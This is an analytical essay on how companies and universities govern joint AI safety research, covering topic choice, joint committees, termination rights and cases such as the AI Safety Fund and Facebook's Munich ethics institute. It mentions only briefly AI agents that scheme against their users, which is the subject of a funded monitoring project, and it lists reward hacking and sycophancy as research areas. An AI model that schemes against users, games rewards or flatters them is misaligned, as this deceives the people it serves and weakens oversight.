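Academics with more applied interests than the median were also 39.5% more likely to propose a project with a company, while those of above-median ability were only 9.1% more likely to do so. Academics who would have needed the largest concessions may never have applied with a company, so existing partnerships probably make conflicts over topics look milder than they are.

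### Do company ties help academics publish?

If a professor lets the company choose the topic too often, her own research may suffer. Some earlier studies found that company ties helped academic output, some found that they hurt it, and others found no effect. One explanation is that the effect depends on the amount of collaboration.

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Industry Collaboration*, Banal-Estañol, Jofre-Bonet and Lawson (2015) followed 3,991 engineering academics at 40 British universities between 1986 and 2007. They calculated what share of each academic's EPSRC funding over the previous five years came from grants with industry partners. Academics published more articles as this share rose to about 31%, and fewer as it rose further.

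Their estimates imply that a lecturer with no patents would publish about 0.95 articles a year if none of her EPSRC money involved industry, 1.21 if 31% did, and 0.63 if all of it did. A similar lecturer without an EPSRC grant would publish about 0.60. On these figures, moderate work with companies brings useful ideas and money, but an academic whose grant money all involves industry loses almost all the benefit of having a grant.

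Productive academics may attract more companies. To account for this, Banal-Estañol and colleagues used differences in academics' opportunities to work with companies, such as the number of manufacturing firms near the university and the share of the department's funding that came from industry. This isolates the effect of collaboration only if those differences don't affect an academic's output in other ways. A department's industry funding might well do so, for instance by paying for shared equipment. The pattern held for applied articles but not for basic ones, whose number had no clear relationship with the industry share.

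More recent but weaker evidence also suggests a benefit. *The Double-Edged Sword of Industry Ties* (2025), a blog post, summarises a study of 11,992 scientists by researchers from Norway, Spain, Sweden and Hungary. Scientists who worked with partners outside academia tended to produce more papers among the 10% most cited, and the link was stronger for joint research than for contacts in which scientists responded to outside requests. We can't tell from this association whether the partners improved the research or chose the best scientists.

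The 31% peak comes from British engineering and shouldn't be treated as a quota for AI safety, where computing costs, publication habits and the pace of research are different. But the reasons for a peak probably apply there too, because a professor who runs five company projects has little time left to notice problems the companies didn't ask about.

### What companies and academics study in AI safety

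None of these engineering studies tests Pereira's model on AI safety partnerships. The closest evidence covers what companies and universities publish separately about safety. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from January 2020 to March 2025. Researchers at six American universities contributed to 795 of them, and the other 383 came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

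The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, mostly before a model's release. Research on ethics and bias, such as errors that vary with a person's race or income, was far more prominent at the universities. Safety as a whole made up a larger share of the companies' papers on generative AI (16%) than of the universities' (12%), when Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions.

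This divide doesn't quite match Pereira's line from applied to general research, since a study of bias can be just as applied as a test for dangerous behaviour. But the argument requires only a range of topics that the two sides value differently. For example, a company that likes testing and a university group that studies bias could develop a test of whether a medical chatbot gives poorer patients worse advice.

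Strauss and colleagues also searched the titles and abstracts of generative AI papers for eight areas where they considered everyday use high-risk. The last column of the table shows the number of university papers per company paper in each area. For generative AI research as a whole, the ratio was about 2.3.

| Area | University papers | Company papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
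| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Influence on behaviour, and reward hacking | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 15 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |

Companies came closest to matching the universities on the topic of accuracy, which includes problems such as invented facts and coding errors. Customers notice these faults, so a company gains directly from fixing them. Academics can publish general methods for doing so. A joint project on accuracy would therefore seem to require little compromise from either side. Misinformation is probably harder, because the harm often falls on people who aren't the company's customers.

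Counts of papers are limited evidence of what each side wants to study. A company may study misinformation intensively without publishing any of the work, and an academic may avoid a topic because she can't get the data. Keyword searches are also imprecise. For example, only 18% of the finance papers were about safety or reliability. The data stop in March 2025, before much of the recent growth in the use of AI agents. Strauss and colleagues also found surprisingly little co-authorship between companies and universities, so the counts mostly describe work they do separately.

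Rival companies may also have some topics in common. The first edition of the Singapore Consensus (2025) suggested that competitors could cooperate on work that gives none of them much of an advantage, such as verification methods, risk evaluations and risk management standards. Competing aircraft manufacturers already share safety information.

A company has less reason to keep such work secret, but also less reason to work hard on it. If a better test for dangerous behaviour would help every developer equally, each would be happy to let the others build it. Large groups can also be hard to coordinate. In the study of 487 engineering projects, Banal-Estañol and colleagues found that each additional company was associated with about 0.17 fewer articles, holding the companies' combined publication record constant.

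### Topics that neither partner wants

A topic can matter for safety and still appeal to neither the company nor the academics. Strauss and colleagues counted only 22 papers in the category that covers persuasion, addictive features and sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user). None dealt with the risk that people become addicted to chatbots or form relationships with them. Only four papers in the whole collection addressed practices for moderating and filtering model output.

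A company might avoid a study of addiction because the findings could help someone sue it. An academic might avoid one because it could require months of private conversation records and still produce no clear result. But 22 papers don't prove that academics lacked interest. Strauss and colleagues also stress that outside researchers rarely get the records they need, and better access might be enough to make the topic attractive.

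If both sides really are uninterested in a topic, moving the project along Pereira's line won't help, because the topic isn't between their favourites. Suppose a successful study of chatbot addiction would be worth 0.3 to the company, 0.4 to the university and 3 to the public in avoided harm. With the university's effort hidden and the other figures as before, the company's effort would be 0.35, the university's 0.2 and the probability of success 0.275. The partners would turn the study down, because their joint gain would be about 0.11, compared with a combined 0.25 from working separately on their favourite projects.

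The public's expected benefit would be 0.275 × 3, or about 0.83, bringing the total to 0.94. The company's favourite project yields only 0.515 if it does nothing for the public. The partners agree completely on a choice that is sensible for them but poor for everyone else.

Pereira also assumes that every success benefits the company, however academic the project. But a convincing study showing that a popular chatbot makes lonely people lonelier could harm the company more than the knowledge helped it. If the company's effort were hidden, the company would then have no commercial reason to help the study succeed, and might prefer it to fail.

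Unless a public funder or a charity helps pay for an unpopular topic, the partners may have the best chance of covering it if they attach it to a popular one. For example, the company and the professor who develop a test for leaks could also agree to repeat it every month for a year after the chatbot's release and publish the results. Neither would gain much from the later rounds, which are repetitive and might embarrass the company. But the contract could require them, because a court could confirm whether they took place.

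## Should one partner or a joint body be in charge?

The company with the leaky chatbot could write the contract for the leak test and let the professor accept or refuse it. Pereira calls this decentralised governance, although it can leave one partner with nearly all the power. Under centralised governance, the two sides set up a joint body that acts for both. This body chooses the project and sets the contributions that a court could verify, such as the number of engineers the company must assign.

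Pereira finds that a joint body is generally better for the two partners taken together. But in the running example, the advantage depends on whether the body can make the company contribute more than it would choose to.

### Why a partner in charge concedes less

A partner in charge has a selfish reason to make the project more attractive to the other partner, because people work harder on topics that interest them. But it will concede less on the topic than a joint body would, since it ignores what the other partner gains from working on something it prefers.

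Suppose the company is in charge and the academics' effort is hidden. At the company's favourite project (x = 0), the company's effort is 0.5, the university's is 0.3 and the probability of success is 0.40. The table shows the effects of starting to move the project towards the academics' interests. The figures are rates per unit of x, so a move of 0.1 would have roughly a tenth of the effect shown.

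| Effect of the move | Company in charge | Joint body that can verify the company's effort |
|---|---|---|
| The company values each success less | −0.20 | −0.275 |
| The academics work harder, which benefits the company | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| The university values each success more | Ignored | +0.22 |
| Total | −0.10 | +0.045 |

The company therefore stays at x = 0, while the joint body moves the project to about x = 0.78. The first loss is larger for the joint body because it holds the company to an effort of 0.8. Successes are then more common, so the company loses more when each one is less valuable.

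Pereira gives two conditions for a company in charge to make any concession at all:

M0 > mf/mu

RU > mf·M0/(mu·M0 − mf)

In the example, M0 is about 1.67 and passes the first limit of 1.25. But RU is 1 and would have to exceed 5, compared with only about 0.47 for the joint body. If the company's effort were ten times as costly (cf = 10), perhaps because it had few engineers to spare, a company in charge would choose a project at about x = 0.13, while a joint body would choose the university's favourite.

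A university in charge would choose its own favourite project, x = 1, but it is much closer to making a concession, and would start to make one if k, the weight of the company's effort, rose from 0.5 to about 0.54. The value the company places on a success changes faster with the topic than the university's does, so a small move away from x = 1 would encourage the engineers a good deal, while the academics would lose relatively little.

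### What a joint body adds

| Who is in charge | Project type (x) | Probability of success | Company's gain | University's gain | Joint net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint body that can verify the company's effort | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.081 | 0.452 | 0.533 |
| Joint body that can verify neither effort | 0 | 0.40 | 0.275 | 0.195 | 0.47 |
| Company | 0 | 0.40 | 0.275 | 0.195 | 0.47 |
| University | 1 | 0.375 | 0.156 | 0.250 | 0.41 |

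A joint body that can't verify either side's effort does no better than the company would if it were in charge alone. A company in charge can promise a level of effort in the contract, but it will promise only 0.5, the level that suits it and that it would choose even if nobody could check.

The stronger joint body adds 0.063. Raising the company's effort on its favourite project accounts for 0.045 of this, and changing the topic adds the other 0.018. In this example, a joint body is worth having only if it can enforce the company's contribution. A steering committee that discusses topics four times a year but can't require the company to send an engineer would add nothing.

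The company has little reason to agree to a joint body, because its gain would fall from 0.275 to 0.081. It would want a fixed payment of at least 0.194 to make up for the loss. The university could afford this, because its own gain would rise by 0.257, but universities don't usually pay companies to give up control.

A smaller grant could have the same effect as a joint body. If the company could reduce its grant in exchange for a more academic topic, it would choose x = 0.78 and promise more effort even when it was in charge, because it could then keep part of the university's gain. The advantage of a joint body in the example therefore assumes that the partners can't compensate each other with fixed payments. That assumption is more realistic for a project with little money than for one with a large grant that the partners could adjust.

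The result also depends on the academics' effort being hidden from the company. If the company were in charge and could verify that effort, the joint gain would be about 0.638, almost the same as the 0.64 that a joint body could achieve. The company would take more of it, leaving the university with 0.125, exactly what it could earn alone, instead of 0.16. The choice of who is in charge would then mainly affect how the gain is divided.

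Pereira's more general version of the model covers projects in which each side's work makes the other's more productive. In such projects, if only the academics' effort is hidden, the joint body should require more effort from the company than it would if all effort were verifiable, because the company's help encourages the academics to work harder. This probably applies to much interpretability research.

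The model leaves out one possible drawback of putting the company in charge. Pereira discusses a theory by Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein in which scientists value control over their own research and dislike taking direction from a company. If the theory is right, the academics might work less when the company is in charge than the example suggests, even on the same topic.

### Corporate agreements that Pereira uses as examples

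In 2000 MIT and the chemicals company DuPont began a five-year, $35 million alliance to develop new materials and processes. Researchers from both sides identified research opportunities together, which Pereira classes as joint management. The partners renewed the alliance in 2005 for another five years.

The engine maker Rolls-Royce took the lead in its 2006 agreement with Pusan National University to develop very light heat exchangers. It expected the work to complement its existing university research centres. Pereira sees this as a lead company choosing a project close to its own interests, though the researchers worked in mixed teams.

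Pereira chose these agreements to illustrate the model, so they aren't a test of it. DuPont and MIT also had similar interests, which would help under any form of governance. The Rolls-Royce agreement was less than two years old when Pereira wrote, so it was too early to judge whether the company's control had worked.

Under the 1998 agreement between Novartis and Berkeley, nobody chose a project for both sides. In practice the academics could follow their own interests, much as if the university had been in charge. A joint body with the power to define a shared project might have helped Novartis without giving it control of the academics' research.

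### A model that seems to favour one partner in charge

*Revenue Distribution in Manufacturer–University Collaborative R&D for Industrial Generic Technologies* (2025), an article in *Sustainability*, appears to contradict Pereira. Decentralised decisions produce the greatest total benefit according to its abstract, but its equations imply the opposite.

The model has a manufacturer and a university that share the revenue from a new technology. Apart from chance, their output is

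G = q·e1^θ·e2^(1 − θ)

where e1 and e2 are the manufacturer's and the university's efforts, θ is the weight of the manufacturer's effort and q measures how productive the collaboration is. Because the formula multiplies the two efforts, the project produces nothing if either side does nothing. The topic is fixed, and the partners decide only how hard to work and how to divide the revenue.

In the decentralised version, the manufacturer commits to a level of effort and names a split, and the university then decides how hard to work. In the centralised version, the partners choose the terms that maximise their total gain. This version covers two cases, one where both partners' efforts can be verified and one where both are hidden.

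The results are easiest to compare when the two efforts matter equally (θ = 0.5). The table scales the largest possible total to 100. It leaves out fixed payments and the university's cost of bearing risk, which is negligible at the values the article uses in its simulations.

| Arrangement | Manufacturer's share of revenue | Manufacturer's gain | University's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
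| Joint decision, both efforts verifiable | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement | 100 |
| Joint decision, both efforts hidden | 50% | 37.5 | 37.5 | 75 |
| Manufacturer in charge | 75% | 50 | 19 | 69 |

The article's proof ranks the three arrangements in this order, which is the reverse of the order in the theorem it is meant to prove. The discussion attributes the supposed advantage of decentralised decisions to flexibility and a better response to the market, but the equations include neither. No assumption in the model reverses Pereira's result.

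The model supports Pereira under different conditions, where both sides' work is essential and the manufacturer motivates the university with money rather than an attractive topic. A manufacturer in charge still gives the university too small a share, because it ignores what the university would gain from a larger one.

As the abstract states, the manufacturer prefers to be in charge and the university prefers a joint decision. At θ = 0.5, the manufacturer would give up a quarter of its gain by sharing control. A company in the stronger bargaining position may therefore reject a joint body that would increase the partners' total gain.

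### The costs of a joint body

A single decision-maker could still be better in practice because it may act faster or know more about the work, and neither model includes these advantages. In Pereira's example, the stronger joint body adds about 13% to what the partners would gain with the company in charge. If meetings, negotiations and delays outweigh that increase, the partners would do better with the company in charge.

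Delay can derail AI research because the company may replace a model before the joint committee approves an experiment on it. If each side has a veto, either can cause further delay by holding up one decision to win a concession on another. A team that has just found something unexpected may also have to wait for the committee's next meeting.

Partners can limit these drawbacks by giving the committee only the larger decisions. The Imperial laboratory has a steering committee, but a director and two associate directors lead it. At Michigan, university staff drew up the shortlist before OpenAI helped make the final choice. Partners can also divide the decisions instead of sharing them, as Meta and outside academics did in their study of the 2020 US election.

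One side may also capture the joint body, so that it no longer acts for both. In the example, the body would keep the project at the company's favourite if it gave the company's gains only about 1.3 times as much weight as the university's. The joint gain would fall only to about 0.51, provided the body still held the company to most of its contribution. Because the university would bear the loss, the partners could easily overlook this kind of capture if they judged the body by its total results.

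A company can still control a committee that has equal numbers from each side. The company's members may be the only ones who know which experiments are technically possible, and the academics may avoid confronting the company if it can withdraw funding.

### Joint decisions in doctoral projects

Joint doctoral projects provide some evidence on whether shared control works. In *Governance mode choice in collaborative Ph.D. projects*, Salimi, Bekkers and Frenken (2015) studied 191 projects that connected a university with companies or public research organisations. They looked at who made decisions, who managed the daily work and how the partners handled disclosure.

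Salimi and colleagues contrast "centralised" governance with "shared" governance, which is the closer of the two to Pereira's joint body. More than two-thirds of the projects chose the centralised form, even though earlier studies had found that shared governance succeeded more often.

*Success factors in university-industry PhD projects*, by Salimi, Bekkers and Frenken, also supports joint decisions. Their survey at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands found that a project was more likely to succeed if the university and its partner made decisions together. The choice of university supervisor was also pivotal.

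These results agree with Pereira's ranking, but they may partly reflect which partners chose to share control. A university and a company that already trust each other will find it easier to make decisions together, and their project might have gone well anyway. A stronger test would compare similar partnerships where the funder had required only some to use a joint body.

Pereira's example suggests that so many partners may choose the less successful form because the partner in charge can lose by sharing control, even when the total gain rises. They may also choose it simply because a single doctoral project is too small to justify a committee. This second reason would matter less for a laboratory with a dozen students, since one committee could serve them all.

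### A contract with the professor or with her university

A company can also sign a contract directly with an academic. In *University–industry interactions*, Bodas Freitas, Geuna and Rossi distinguish these personal contracts from institutional agreements, in which the university is a party. Personal contracts were common in Germany by the late nineteenth century and in the United States by the early twentieth, long before most universities had offices to manage their dealings with industry.

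*The governance of formal university–industry interactions*, an article based on surveys of companies and inventors in Piedmont, Italy, explains the choice between one partner and a joint body by the costs of organising the work.

| | Personal contract | Institutional agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs with the company | The academic, as an outside consultant | A representative of the university |
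| Scope of the project | The company keeps control | The parties often negotiate it |
| Cost of coordinating the work | The company bears it | The two sides share it |
| Cost to the company of monitoring the academic | Relatively high | Low, because she works as a university employee |

A personal contract therefore resembles Pereira's case of a company in charge. It probably suits a task that the company can define in advance, such as having a cryptographer check one security feature. An institutional agreement makes more sense if the work has many interdependent parts, because someone has to coordinate them and the partners can share the cost.

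The two accounts differ on monitoring. Pereira suggests that companies moved from large agreements towards contracts with individual scientists partly because joint work makes effort easier to see. But according to the Piedmont article, a self-employed consultant is relatively expensive to monitor. Both may be right, because a professor who works alongside the company's engineers is easier to monitor than a consultant who sends a report every three months.

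Institutional agreements are easier to count than personal contracts, which don't appear in the university technology office records that researchers often use. Studies based on these records may overstate how common joint control is. Records of AI safety research could have the same gap if professors advise companies under contracts that don't involve the university.

### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund is an unusually clear example of an AI safety programme changing who is in charge. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In October 2023 they committed more than $10 million to the fund, together with the philanthropic donors the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology investor Jaan Tallinn. The money was for independent researchers at universities,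 research institutions and start-ups, mainly to develop ways of testing models for dangerous capabilities.

The Meridian Institute, rather than the companies, administered the fund at first, with support from an advisory committee of independent experts, company experts and people with grantmaking experience (Frontier Model Forum, *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*). The companies could therefore have had some influence from the start. Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) also described plans to draw on the member companies' technical and operational expertise. That expertise could help an administrator judge proposals, but it could also let the companies influence which of their weaknesses researchers studied.

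For the first round of AI Safety Fund grants, in April 2024, Meridian invited selected researchers instead of holding an open competition. The round funded only studies of deployed versions of models, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Researchers could study systems already in use, so they depended less on hidden help from company engineers. The restriction also ruled out work on models before release, when a company could fix a problem before it harmed anyone.

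An open call followed in November 2024, when AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) invited proposals on AI and cybersecurity for projects of up to a year. The fund planned to support eight to ten projects across cybersecurity and biosecurity, with grants of $350,000 to $600,000. It described itself as independent of its funders and promised that criticizing them would not disqualify an applicant. Applicants had to comply with a conflict-of-interest policy, and the selection criteria included a plan for feedback from other researchers.

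Proposals were due on 20 January 2025. In June, Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund. On 11 December, nearly 11 months after the deadline, the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients of more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. The wait was almost as long as the longest project the call allowed, although some teams may have heard earlier. Meridian's closure may have caused part of the delay, so the wait isn't a fair measure of how long pooled funds usually take.

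Four of the 11 recipients were universities: the California Institute of Technology, Morgan State, Illinois and Toronto. The others included Apollo Research, which was to build monitors for AI agents that scheme against their users, and FAR.AI, which was to measure the gap between models' safety and attackers' abilities. Both projects could produce results that embarrass the companies behind the fund. This is some evidence that the companies didn't block critical work after the handover, but the Forum hasn't said whether Meridian had chosen the recipients before then. It also hasn't said whether the advisory committee still exists.

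The Forum now reserves the remaining money for narrowly scoped projects on urgent bottlenecks in AI safety and security, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. In Pereira's terms, a narrow brief could bring the projects closer to what the companies favour. It could also be a sensible way to spend what is left, since the December grants alone used a large part of the original sum. An outsider would need to see the proposals the Forum rejected, and the reasons it gave, to tell these explanations apart.

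The fund's history shows that independent management can end without any funder breaking a promise. It isn't evidence that the companies wanted independent management to end, because Meridian was winding down all its operations. We also can't tell from this one fund how the change affected the quality or direction of the research, because there is no comparable fund that kept its administrator.

Funders could reduce the risk by naming a successor in advance, or by requiring the advisory committee to approve one. The Alignment Project has a different safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute oversees the project and the charity Renaissance Philanthropy administers OpenAI's grant, so the institute could appoint a replacement if Renaissance closed. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reported OpenAI's statement that its money does not influence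 the selection process. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology put that contribution at £5.6 million in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI could refuse to contribute again, but the fund would lose only about a fifth of its money.

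## Should the company be able to stop the work?

A termination right lets a partner end the agreement or withhold further payments before the work is complete. A university group with a single sponsor could lose all its money this way, while a pooled fund can survive the departure of one company. Economic theory is divided on whether a company should want this right, because the threat of stopping may keep researchers on the agreed project, but they may also work harder if nobody can stop it.

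A company may want to stop safety research because the research has found a flaw in its product. Suppose the professor testing the customer-service chatbot finds, halfway through the project, that it gives out customers' addresses. If the company had an unrestricted right to stop the work, it could end the funding and say that its priorities had changed.

### The argument for a right to stop

*Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements* (Lerner and Malmendier, 2008) studies drug companies that pay smaller biotechnology firms to do research. The researchers might spend the money on other projects, or on analyses that interest only other scientists, which is a form of moral hazard. For example, the drug-delivery firm ALZA and the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy signed a research agreement in 1978, quarrelled over ALZA's work with third parties and its scientists' publications, and parted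 at the end of 1981.

If the contract can list the experiments, the company can require them. If it can't, the company may see that the researchers have drifted from the project but be unable to prove it in court. A court can confirm that the company ended the agreement, though, so the contract can specify what happens then. Lerner and Malmendier call this an option contract. The company may stop the work at any time, and if it does, it also receives broad property rights, which cover the researchers' side discoveries as well as the intended product.

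In an example with invented numbers, the company pays 3 at the start. The project is worth 10 to the company if the researchers concentrate on it and 4 if they drift. Their side discoveries and scientific reputation are worth 2 to them if they concentrate and 5 if they drift. If the company stops the project, it can keep half the project's value, and the side discoveries are worth a fifth as much to the company as to the researchers.

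Now suppose the company must pay another 1 if it continues and nothing if it stops. If the researchers have drifted, the company gets 3 whether it continues or stops, and Lerner and Malmendier assume that it stops. The researchers then lose their side discoveries and receive nothing. If the researchers have concentrated, the company gets 9 by continuing and only 5.4 by stopping, so it continues. The researchers therefore do best by concentrating.

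| Contract | Company's gain | Researchers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court can verify the research effort | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Effort hidden, no right to stop | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Effort hidden, option contract | 6 | 3 | 9 |

The option contract restores the full total, but the company has to pay 1 to make its threat believable. The company would rather specify the work when it can, so option contracts should be more common where the work is hard to specify. This prediction applies to research firms that are short of cash. A firm with money could agree to pay the company if the agreement ended, and the option would then cost the company nothing extra.

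The payments also have to keep the company from abusing its right to stop the work. If the company could finish the project equally well alone, it would gain 0.4 by taking over after the researchers had done good work. The contract would then have to charge it more than 0.4 for stopping, but no more than 1, because with a higher fee the company would put up with researchers who drifted.

### What biotechnology firms put in their contracts

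Lerner and Malmendier tested the prediction on 580 agreements between firms from 1980 to 2001, excluding agreements with universities. They counted the work as easy to specify if the agreement had a lead product candidate, meaning a particular compound or process to develop. There was none in 37% of the agreements, and another 11% were ambiguous.

Almost all the agreements (97%) contained some termination right. In 39%, the financing company had an unconditional right to terminate. Lerner and Malmendier counted a right as unconditional if the company could stop for any cause, for "breach", or because continuing seemed unwise. Only 11% combined an unconditional right with broad property rights, as the theory requires.

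That combination appeared in 15% of the agreements without a lead product and 9% of those with one. Lerner and Malmendier estimated that the odds of it were 97% higher without a lead product, after adjusting for differences such as the date and the research firm's finances and patents.

Termination rights on their own were no more common when the work was hard to specify. This counts against the explanation that companies only wanted a way out in case the researchers proved incompetent, because a company with that worry would have little use for the researchers' side discoveries.

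Research firms also seem tempted to drift from the work they are financed to do. The median research firm had signed four other research agreements in the previous three years. In a sample of 100 contracts, the research firms' patents cited about twice as many non-patent sources, mostly scientific articles, as the financing companies' patents did.

The evidence is weaker on whether the option contract works, because Lerner and Malmendier studied what firms wrote into their agreements and didn't measure whether researchers then drifted less. Even among agreements without a lead product, 85% lacked the full combination. They also couldn't rule out that firms without a well-developed product had less bargaining power and had to accept harsher terms, although several of their results make this less likely.

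Companies care about the termination clause. An earlier version, Lerner and Malmendier (2005), quotes a description of termination terms as "probably the most heavily negotiated" part of biotechnology research agreements, at least in time spent. It also compares these terms with venture capital, where investors pay in stages and can refuse the next payment.

The argument for letting the company stop the work is weaker when the researchers work at a university. A university is unlikely to give a company the rights to a professor's unrelated discoveries, and without those rights the company can only threaten to stop paying. If it did stop paying, a tenured professor would keep her job. The students and junior researchers on the grant would suffer most, although they have the least say over whether the project drifts.

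### The argument for giving up the right

Lacetera (2009) argues the opposite in *Different Missions and Commitment Power in R&D Organizations*. A company can cancel or redirect a project in its own laboratory when commercial prospects change. Its scientists know this and care what other scientists think of their work, so they have less reason to commit to a project that might never produce a publishable result. A university has a different mission and may want to finish a scientifically valuable project even if the product has no future. By placing the work there, the company makes a believable promise not to stop or alter it.

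This promise makes the company less flexible. To measure the loss, consider the running example at the company's favourite project, with the company's effort fixed at 0.8. Suppose that after the academics have done most of the work, there is an even chance that the company learns a success would be worth nothing to it. A success would still be worth 0.6 to the academics.

If the company can stop the work, it will do so whenever it gets this bad news. The academics then expect to finish only half the time, so their effort falls from 0.3 to 0.15. When the news is good, the probability of success falls from 0.55 to 0.475. The company therefore loses 0.5 × 0.075, or about 0.038, by having the right to stop. But half the time, it avoids paying to finish a useless project. It should give up the right if finishing such a project would cost less than 0.075, and keep it otherwise.

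In the symbols of the running example, with q for the chance of bad news, that limit is

(1 − q)·(1 − k)²·VU·VF/cu

The promise is worth more when success depends more on the academics' effort and when the academics value the result highly. It is worth less when bad news is likely, because the company then gains from fewer successes.

Lacetera finds patterns consistent with the model in a sample of agreements between companies and universities, other large samples, and case studies. Agreements between companies and universities resemble AI safety partnerships more closely than contracts between biotechnology firms do. But companies may send scientific projects to universities because the right experts work there, which could produce the same pattern even if commitment played no part in the decision.

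In the theory by Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), a company that directs scientists' work must also pay them more than a university would, because scientists dislike taking direction. The higher pay is worthwhile only if the company gains enough from keeping the scientists on practical work.

Suppose a product worth 100 needs four successful stages of research, each with a 50% chance of success if the scientist takes the practical approach. Before salaries, practical work is worth 50 at the last stage, 25 at the third, 12.5 at the second and about 6 at the first, because most early ideas fail later. If a scientist needs an extra 15 in salary to give up her preferred approach, the first two stages belong in a university and the last two in a company.

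On this view, a company should keep control over an engineer who is fitting a proven monitoring method to its chatbot, and leave an academic free to look for kinds of failure that nobody has described yet. However, the theory doesn't always favour freedom in early safety research. If an early result could prevent a great deal of harm, it may be worth directing people towards it. A public funder would have a better reason to do so than a company, which may not bear much of the harm.

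### When each argument applies

Lerner and Malmendier treat scientific interest as a distraction from the project, whereas Lacetera treats it as the reason researchers work on it. Both can be right about different projects. If a company pays a professor to run routine checks on its chatbot, she has little reason to do them well, and the threat of losing the grant may help. If the project is already close to her own research, the threat adds little and could make her hold back her best ideas.

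The right to stop is also more useful if the company can tell whether the academics are really trying. In Lerner and Malmendier's main model, the company observes this perfectly. A company that sees only an annual report might stop a project that is slow because it is difficult. The academics would then have reason to choose questions that are more likely to give quick results, which is a poor way to look for unknown failures.

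### When the result is unwelcome

Neither model covers a company that would lose if the research succeeded, but the option contract example extends easily to this case. Suppose the researchers do honest work and are about to expose a failure in the company's product. The company gets 9 minus the damage from exposure if it continues the work, and 5.4 if it stops. If stopping keeps the failure secret, the company will stop once the damage reaches 3.6.

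Raising the fee for stopping to 2 would make the company put up with damage of up to 5.6. But the company would also keep paying researchers who had drifted, since stopping would bring it only 1 and continuing would bring it 3. The researchers would know this and drift. The company could restore the threat of stopping by promising a larger payment for continuing, but the limit would then fall back to 3.6. No combination of the two payments can raise the limit further without letting the researchers drift, because the fee is the same whether they have cheated the company or embarrassed it.

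Lacetera's argument has a similar problem. In the running example, suppose the bad news is that a success would cost the company 0.2 in lost sales. The probability of success is 0.55 if the academics know the work will continue, so the expected loss is 0.11. This exceeds the limit of 0.075, and the company would want to keep its right to stop even if finishing the project cost nothing.

The legal wording makes abuse hard to detect. Lerner and Malmendier point out that no court would second-guess a company that ended an agreement because it thought continuing was "unwise". This lets a company stop the work when researchers are wasting the money but it can't prove it. It also lets a company end the agreement opportunistically, just after seeing the professor's first results.

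A company's right to stop the work may affect research even if the company never uses it. Academics who know that their funding could end next year may avoid proposing the experiment most likely to annoy the sponsor, and nobody outside would notice. AlgorithmWatch's *How Big Tech Charms and Bullies European Politicians, Journalists and Academics* describes an early example from the car industry. Studebaker funded a nominally independent institute under the traffic researcher McClintock and probably never interfered in the research, but McClintock dropped earlier views about limiting car use and began to call for more and larger roads. This is a single case, and McClintock may have had other reasons.

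How much the threat matters depends on where else academics can find money. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) examined the funding of computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. It found that 58% of AI ethics faculty look to large technology companies for money. When it also counted support during graduate study and earlier jobs, the figure was 32 of the 33 whose funding sources it could identify. A professor who once interned at Google isn't necessarily dependent on Google, so the second figure is weak evidence of present pressure. The first suggests that many academics who lost one company's money would probably have to ask another company.

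### Facebook and the Technical University of Munich

In January 2019 Facebook announced that it would support a new Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) with an "initial" $7.5 million over five years. The announcement, Quiñonero Candela's *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute*, called the institute independent, named Christoph Lütge, a TUM professor of business ethics, as its leader, and listed safety among its topics. It did not mention any right to stop the payments. TUM's own announcement, *New Research Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, described the support as "without further specifications".

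Lütge told Times Higher Education the following month that there were clear written statements that the institute was "entirely free" to spend the money on any research it liked. Lütge also said the advisory board would have no Facebook employees and the institute was looking for other backers.

In July Verena Osgyan, a Green member of the Bavarian parliament, asked the state government whether it knew what the contract contained. The science ministry replied that it did not have the text, but it ruled out any influence by Facebook (Bayerischer Landtag, *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019*, 2019). It cited the university's assurance that the money came without conditions, TUM's codes of conduct on fundraising and research, and the planned independent advisory board. The institute opened that October with its first research projects, and AIwire's *TUM Institute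 for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence Officially Opened* (2019) still described the money as a donation "not subject to any condition".

By January 2020 the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung had disclosed parts of the confidential agreement. Facebook could reportedly end the funding at any time after a first payment of $1.5 million. The agreement also named Lütge as director, and the university needed Facebook's written approval to appoint anyone else. In AlgorithmWatch's narrower account of the newspaper's findings, Facebook could withhold the money from year to year if it disliked the institute's personnel.

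The university's statements are partly compatible with the reported terms, since the institute may have been free to spend each payment as it wished without any assurance of the next one. But "without any conditions" was a misleading description of an agreement that gave the sponsor a say over the director. The ministry could have discovered this by asking to read the contract.

The two terms are also more worrying together. Donors often support a particular scholar, and many grants depend on annual renewal. With both terms, however, the university could not replace the director without the sponsor's consent, and the sponsor could withdraw four-fifths of the money if it disliked the director's work. Any director would therefore have a reason to keep the sponsor happy, whatever their integrity.

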